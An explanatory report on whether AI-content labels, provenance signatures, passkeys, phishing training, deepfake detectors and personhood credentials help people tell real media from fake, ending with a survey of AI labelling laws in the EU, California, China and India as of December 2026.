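Labelling some items can make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by testing fact-checkers' warnings on more than 6,000 Americans. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false stories. When some of the false stories had a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those stories but rose to 36.2% for the other false stories. Readers apparently assumed that the unmarked stories had passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

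A missing AI label is only weak evidence that an image is real. If 20 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of them, as the networks did in one audit, about 13 of the 93 unlabelled images are AI-made. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's suspicion only from 20% to 14%. It also gives no evidence about whether a real photograph has a false caption.

The side effect doesn't appear in every experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found none when they put AI labels on headlines, perhaps because people treat text and pictures differently.

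People sometimes take an AI label as a sign that content is false. Altay and Gilardi found that readers trusted a headline less if it had an AI label, even when it was true, partly because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. In an experiment with more than 400 participants, reported by The Debrief, AI labels raised the credibility of false science posts and lowered that of correct ones. By contrast, *It Works When It Works* found in two experiments on political images that labels changed people's view of who had made the image but not whether they thought it true.

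The type of content may explain some of this, since readers can weigh an argument whoever wrote it, which they can't do with a picture of an event. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages arguing for or against a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

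### Would better design make signals work?

Supporters of labels reply that these experiments tested poor labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how an item was made with labels that warn of harm. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how platforms could credit the use of AI, concludes from these results that warnings of harm are better at discouraging people from sharing. A platform can add such a warning only after somebody has judged the post misleading, which is much harder than establishing that AI made it.

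Labels could also be more specific. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that most research has neglected labels that show which parts of an image AI altered. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested a display with 81 people that showed how much of a text has traceable sources. It warns that such a measure would favour well-documented knowledge over oral histories and languages with few digital records.

Another remedy is to mark genuine items as well. When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" tags to some true stories, the share of unmarked false stories that people would consider sharing fell from 36.2% to 26.9%. Unmarked stories then looked unchecked instead of approved. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend certifying authentic material. Young and colleagues want more research on how people respond to a mixture of files with and without provenance, which is what users will see for years.

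Small changes to wording and layout have had little effect. Feng and colleagues tried 18 versions of their provenance indicator and found no significant differences between them. Thompson and colleagues tested 14 ways of displaying company names and web addresses, some of them on a fake Google login page at a tinyurl.com address, and none significantly improved people's understanding.

Thompson and colleagues think warnings that interrupt people are more promising than badges, and there is good evidence for this. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported on more than 25 million browser warnings that people saw in ordinary use. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty certificates but 70% of Chrome's. The design of the warnings probably matters, though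 the two browsers also had different users.

But an interrupting warning needs to be right nearly every time, or people learn to dismiss it. Browsers can do this for phishing because they have lists of known phishing sites. Image detectors can't yet, because where fakes are rare, most of the images they flag are real.

### Training people to spot the fake

Companies also train people to spot deception instead of improving the signals they see. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health over eight months of 2023. The hospital system sent each employee a simulated phishing email about once a month. Employees in the four training groups who clicked the link saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

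The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more, with failure rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. About 310 of 1,000 untrained staff would click on the holiday email, compared with about 308 of 1,000 trained staff, and an attacker may need only one click. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

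The lessons may have failed because people ignored them. More than half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Everyone had to take annual security training, so the trial measured what the lessons added to it. Employees who had just taken the annual course did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier. Some people who click don't go on to give away a password, so the trial overstates how many would have lost their accounts.

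### How a passkey refuses the wrong site

A passkey is a digital key that replaces a password. A security key is a small device that does the same job when the user plugs it in or taps it on a phone. Both use digital signatures, but the user doesn't have to check anything.

1. When she sets up the passkey, her phone creates a secret key and a public key. It sends the public key to the bank and stores the secret key under the address bank.example.
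2. When she next logs in, the bank sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes the number to the phone, together with the address of the site that is asking. The phone looks for a key stored under that address.
4. She unlocks the phone with her fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone signs the random number and the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the number and the address are the right ones.

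Suppose an email sends her to bank-login.example, which looks exactly like the bank's site. The browser sends the phone the site's actual address, the phone finds no key for it, and she has nothing to give away. The fraudster can pass on a fresh random number from the real bank, but the browser won't let his site ask for the bank's key. A six-digit code sent by text message doesn't protect her in this way, because she can type it into the fake page and the fraudster can use it seconds later.

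In July 2018, Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring staff to use security keys. Companies tend to publicise such successes, and Google had no control group. But a phishing campaign in summer 2022 allows a rough comparison. Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, which then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare's staff used security keys and had no code to type, so the attackers could not get in. Staff at Twilio, another internet company, fell for similar messages, and the attackers reached customer data.

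In Google's 2019 research on account theft among ordinary users, a code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds.

Attackers can still get around a passkey. If a bank keeps passwords as a fallback, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the customer that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password. A caller can persuade a help desk to reset an account, perhaps with a cloned voice, and malware can steal the file that keeps a user logged in. A passkey also protects only the login, so it doesn't stop a customer from logging in to her real bank and sending money to a fraudster she believes is her son.

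### Where a machine can refuse

A passkey can block a login to the wrong site because the phone stores the correct site for each passkey, the customer reaches every site through the browser, and a login blocked by mistake does little harm, since she can go to the real address and try again. Other channels meet these conditions less well.

| | Known right answer | Machine at the gate | Safe to block |
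|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey login | Yes | Browser and phone | Yes |
| News feed | For few posts | Platform | Rarely |
| Call from a bank | For some numbers | Phone carriers | Usually |
| Call from a relative | The saved number | Weak | No |

A social network handles every upload, so it can block any of them. But it has no list of genuine events to check videos against, and blocking unsigned files would remove nearly all the honest ones. It could block a narrower class of posts, such as advertisements that use a bank's name but don't come from the bank's account. Search engines did something similar with advertisements from uncertified pharmacies.

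Defences against fake bank calls depend only partly on what the customer does. Many organisations have numbers that only receive calls, so carriers can block any call that displays one without judging the caller's voice. Britain's tax authority had carriers do this with its best-known helpline numbers in 2019, and reported that scam calls showing those numbers fell to zero. Fraudsters can switch to other numbers, though, and a customer may believe a caller whose number she doesn't recognise. Some banks' apps now show whether the bank is on the phone to the customer. That check is reliable, but it only helps if she opens the app and looks.

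Family calls are the hardest case. A grandmother's phone has her grandson's number, but a fraudster can spoof it, and the grandson might have a good reason to ring from someone else's phone. Blocking every unfamiliar number would also block calls from the hospital. Families can agree on a code word or promise always to ring back, but someone who thinks her grandson is in a police cell has to remember to do it. A bank's delay on first transfers to new accounts applies even if she forgets, but it would also hold up money that a grandson really needed that night.

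## Who gets authenticated, and who decides?

A bank that holds up an honest payment delays its customer by a few days. Honest people could lose much more if viewers stopped believing pictures without a record of origin, because some people can't get such a record and others would be in danger if their pictures carried one. WITNESS, which has helped people use video in human rights work for over thirty years, raises this worry as a member of the Content Credentials coalition (C2PA). *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) explains that WITNESS joined when the coalition formed in 2021 and co-chairs its Threats and Harms Task Force.

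### Why unsigned media could become suspect

WITNESS (2025) predicts a divide between content with a verifiable origin and content without one. Many genuine pictures will never have a verifiable origin, because they predate the technology or come from software that the standard doesn't support. WITNESS fears that courts will dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata, and that platforms will force people who criticise the powerful to choose "between visibility and safety". It supports signing as one marker of authenticity among several, but argues that nobody should automatically discredit unsigned content.

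Some supporters of signing hope that missing credentials will come to raise suspicion, which is roughly what WITNESS fears. The news standards body IPTC writes that Content Credentials are removable by design, and hopes that their absence will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that anyone can strip a signed record before posting a fake, so checkers can deter this only by treating a missing record as a reason for suspicion. For that to be fair, real media must carry records too.

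In the earlier example of a million uploads, an unsigned file was as likely to be fake as genuine once people signed 99% of the genuine ones. If people sign 99.9%, only 990 genuine files remain unsigned, and 91% of unsigned files are fake. Viewers are then right to doubt an unsigned video, so media literacy lessons can't stop them from doubting the genuine ones. Many of the people behind the 990 files would probably have old phones or good reasons to hide.

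*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares the coming shift to signed media with the web's move to encryption. By the time Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018, a site's owner could get a free certificate within minutes without giving a name. Signing a photograph as it is taken requires an approved device or app, which is harder to get. Regulators can give slow adopters more time, as the FDA has done with small pharmacies, but small phone carriers are an example of how long the resulting gap can last.

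### Filming the police

Suppose a woman films two police officers beating a man below her window, and she has reason to fear them. If her phone is old, the video has no record of its origin, and the police can say that AI made it. WITNESS (2026) calls such denials a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. Investigators could match the street and the shadows, as they did with the missile video from Minab, but experts examine few videos of beatings that closely.

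If someone's phone signs her videos, the record helps her answer the police but may also help them find her. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* illustrates the danger with fictional scenarios, some of which appear in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In one, a filmmaker's editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it, then attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She sends a clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

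Leaving out a signer's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous, although IPTC points out that nobody has to enter identifying data. Suppose 40 people in a city use a particular signing app. Someone trying to trace an anonymous clip signed by that app can narrow the search from the whole city to those 40 people. Locations and times from months of clips could narrow it further. Some tools for checking files also contact a server that logs the viewer's internet address.

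The woman's safest option today is probably to publish through a newsroom. IPTC recommends that publishers delete the whole incoming record and sign a new one containing only what they will vouch for. The public then relies on the newsroom's reputation. This protects her if she can find a newsroom that wants the clip and can't be forced to identify her. But it also hides the phone's signature, her best technical evidence against the claim that AI made the video.

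### Detectors make more mistakes about some people

Without a signature, the woman may have to rely on a detector, and detectors can make more mistakes on some groups' work than on others'.

In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the test essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All but two of the test essays were flagged by at least one detector. The likely reason is that these detectors measured how surprising each word was, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. The average for the test essays fell to about 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary.

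The best text detectors seem to have largely stopped mistaking the writing of English learners for AI text. Pangram Labs reports eight false flags in about 25,000 essays by learners, although that is the company's own test. Older and cheaper tools may still have the problem.

There is similar evidence for faces and voices. In 2021 Loc Trinh and Yan Liu found that the error rates of three face-deepfake detectors differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between racial and gender groups. *FairSSD* (2024) ran six synthetic-speech detectors on more than 900,000 recordings and found that most were biased by gender, age and accent.

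An average can hide such a gap. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 genuine calls, 10,000 of them from callers with a particular accent. Its detector wrongly flags 5% of those calls (500) and 1% of the rest (900). The overall false-positive rate looks low at 1.4%, but the callers with that accent make a tenth of the calls and receive about 36% of the false alarms.

Even a watermark detector that made no errors could be unfair. Techdirt objects that a label showing only that someone used AI groups deceivers with non-native speakers and disabled people who use it to help them write.

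### Who controls the trust list

Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's published policy can join the official trust list (C2PA, 2025). Makers of cameras, apps and other signing products apply separately. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, they sign a legal agreement with C2PA, submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from its staff. A product can get a certificate only after the programme has accepted it.

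People and newspapers are not on this list. Publishers can add their names with a second certificate, and IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers. IPTC approves applicants itself, without judging the quality or truth of their work.

The Joint Development Foundation, the coalition's legal home, publishes a charter that puts a steering committee in charge. The committee tries to reach consensus, and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of its active members. Its ten members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. If all ten vote, eight must agree, so any three can block a decision. Under the charter, a steering member pays $27,000 a year and a general member $5,000, and both must also join the Linux Foundation. Contributors pay nothing but have no vote in these decisions. Appeals go to the chairperson and the same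 committee.

At least six of the ten offer AI image generators, so companies oversee the rules for admitting their competitors. There is no public sign that they have abused this position. Weak vetting may be the more immediate problem. When the programme opened in June 2025, applicants vouched for their own compliance. A month earlier, Scott Perry, who helped to set it up, had admitted that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). The plan was to add independent checks and fees later.

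Certification is cheap for a large company. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the cost comes from building signing into the newsroom's systems. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove announces that his company, SSL.com, will give developers a free one-year certificate at the lowest security level for accepted products. It includes up to 10,000 timestamps, which an app with 1,000 users would use up after ten pictures per user.

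Early adopters can also lose trust when the rules change. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under that list remain valid under the old rules, but the coalition encourages developers of checking tools to distinguish them from files signed under the new ones. Viewers may therefore come to trust a photographer's work less because she uses an early signing camera.

### How a government or company could use it

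A government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. In a report quoted by Techdirt, WITNESS warns that such a law would need no change to the standard. The infrastructure couldn't distinguish this requirement from legitimate uses of identity, such as a news agency naming its staff. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what they can reveal.

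Instead of capturing the coalition's list, a government could order platforms to use its own. When Kazakhstan tried something similar with web certificates, the browser makers refused. A social network with local staff and a local licence would find it harder to refuse. A company could exclude people without banning anyone, for example by ranking signed videos higher, so that people without approved phones lost their audience.

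Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory propose an independent body to review products that meet the technical rules but break the law or violate human rights. It could recommend that authorities revoke a product's certificates. Its members would come from many regions, and its decisions would be open to appeal. Appeals would matter because a government could complain to the body about an app that its critics use. The coalition's own assessment, which WITNESS led, lists 38 possible harms. In 2025, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it was too early to tell whether the coalition would prioritise preventing them.

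### Signing without revealing the signer

WITNESS wants records to describe how a file was made without identifying who made it. The core standard already works this way, since names are optional. But ordinary certificates contain a fixed public key and serial number, so anyone can tell when two pictures were signed with the same certificate.

Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture. Paquin, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, notes that the issuing authority can still recognise each one. The woman at the window would therefore depend on the issuer not keeping, or not handing over, anything that connects a certificate to her phone.

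Cryptography can offer more protection, because it is possible to prove that you know a secret without revealing it. In a toy version, the woman's secret is 7. She publishes the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, which is 13. To prove that she knows the 7:

1. She picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The checker replies with a random number, say 3.
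3. She multiplies the 3 by her secret and adds her 4, which gives 25. She sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (She uses 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 divided by 23 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The checker works out 2³, which is 8, and 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8 when divided by 23.

The two results match, and the checker still doesn't know the 7, because her random 4 hides it. Someone without the secret could pass only by guessing the checker's number in advance. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the secret, but real systems use enormous ones.

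More elaborate proofs of this kind, called zero-knowledge proofs, can hide the whole certificate. Paquin has built a prototype that converts an ordinary signed file into one that proves that nobody has changed the file since the conversion, that the signer's certificate was valid, and that a trusted authority issued it. A second prototype uses BBS signatures. The authority signs a set of facts about the holder once, and the holder can then reveal any one of them, such as membership of a news agency, in a way that even the authority can't trace. Neither prototype is ready for use, because the current standard doesn't support BBS signatures and today's checking tools can't read the zero-knowledge version.

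Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. The prototypes suggest a compromise, in which an authority knows which phones it has certified but not which phone signed which file. This makes cheating harder to trace. If someone extracted the key from one phone and signed fakes with it, those fakes would look like everyone else's files. Each proof would also have to show that the hidden certificate was not on a revocation list, and someone would first have to find out which phone's certificate to add to it.

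### Proving that someone is a person

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a real person without naming her. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a person and gives her only one credential. When she joins a website, her phone combines the credential's secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym, which stays the same on that site but differs on every other. The site can therefore limit her to one account, but neither the site nor the issuer can connect her accounts across sites. The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break the cryptography.

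Personhood credentials limit the number of fake accounts but don't show whether content is authentic. A holder can post an AI-generated video or rent out the credential. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to rent credentials from about 10,000 people, which would cost $200,000 at $20 each. That would discourage bot networks but do little to deter a fraudster who needs only one account to post a fake.

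The issuer of a credential decides who gets one. Adler and colleagues warned about unequal access and the power of issuers, and suggested having several issuers. But someone with credentials from five issuers could hold five accounts. World, the best-known attempt at such a system, was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and scans people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. A credential can be private when people use it even if the issuer collects very sensitive data to create it.

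### The law in December 2026

| | Marks on synthetic media | Provenance for real media | Checks by platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems | No | Not under Article 50 |
| California | Since 2 August 2026, for large providers | New cameras and phones from 2028 | For existing records, from 2027 |
| China | Since 1 September 2025 | No | Yes, including for signs of AI |
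| India | Since 20 February 2026 | No | Large platforms must check users' declarations |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). This postponement came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt, another law firm. People who make deepfakes with AI or publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose this, with some exceptions.

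Companies can use the Commission's voluntary code of practice to show compliance. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. Enforcement has barely begun, since the first national AI enforcement office opened in Poland on 28 October. A separate ban on using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, covering a harm that neither marks nor detectors address well.

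California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, providers of these generators have had to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free checking tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance records that follow a recognised standard, show them to users and not knowingly strip them, but they don't have to run detectors. Sites that host models for download must not knowingly offer generators that leave out the marks, a rule meant to reach open-weight models. From 2028, new cameras and phones must by default record the device's maker and model and the time. The record doesn't include the owner's name, and owners can turn it off.

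China requires AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata, or for other signs of AI if it is missing, and label suspected cases. Providers can give a user an unlabelled file on request, but they must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Anonymity was already rare because Chinese platforms generally require users to register under their real names.

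India's rules require synthetic media to carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask users to declare synthetic uploads and use technical measures to verify those declarations. In practice, this verification relies on the kind of detectors that did badly on images from social media. The rules also cut the deadline for obeying official takedown orders from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to investigate a disputed video. South Korea and Vietnam are among the other countries that regulate AI labels, according to Indicator.

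### Marks that nobody can make permanent

California requires hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. India's rules and the AI Act have similar qualifications. Nobody can yet make such a mark, since screenshots discard signed records and attackers can remove watermarks. The qualification means companies don't have to do the impossible, but it leaves courts to decide how much effort is enough.

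Young and colleagues recommend that laws require only methods that are ready for use, and that the requirements become stricter as the technology improves. 凤凰网 reports that the EU's duty to mark already applies, but the common technical standards for marking are still in preparation. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the C2PA specifications fall short, and the danger is that policymakers will rely on them too heavily.

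Supporters of legislation reply that companies have not kept even the promises that are technically easy. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its audit of AI labels showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His case is good for platforms, because they can keep a record already attached to a file without any new technology. The case for requiring permanent marks is much weaker, since a forger can use a model that adds none.
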